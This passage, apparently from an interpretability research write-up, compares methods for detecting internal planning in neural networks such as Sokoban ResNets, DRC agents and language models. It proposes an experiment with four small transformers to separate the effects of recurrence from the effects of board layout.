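| Writing in a different plan | No | Unknown for plans of several steps | A text task whose steps must come in a fixed order |
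| Reading the output after each layer or iteration | No | No | Readouts of later steps as well as the next one |
| Explaining the plan from the weights | No in small networks, though shared weights make it easier | No in small networks | The same analysis of a Sokoban ResNet |

Checkable future steps help with all of these methods, but researchers strictly need them only to find out whether a plan is *correct*.

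The results for probes and edits are the most reliable, because ResNets and DRC agents play the same game on the same kind of board. No equally good comparison exists for board layout, because language models differ from Sokoban agents in what they learn as well as in how their input is arranged.

Training four small transformers on the same Sokoban levels could separate the effects of recurrence and board layout. Two would have one vector per square, as Leela does, and two would receive the starting position as text, followed by the moves so far. In each pair, one network would apply the same layers repeatedly and the other would reach the same depth with distinct layers. If probes found a plan in the networks with one vector per square but missed it in equally skilled networks that read text, the difference would come from the board layout and not from the ability to plan.
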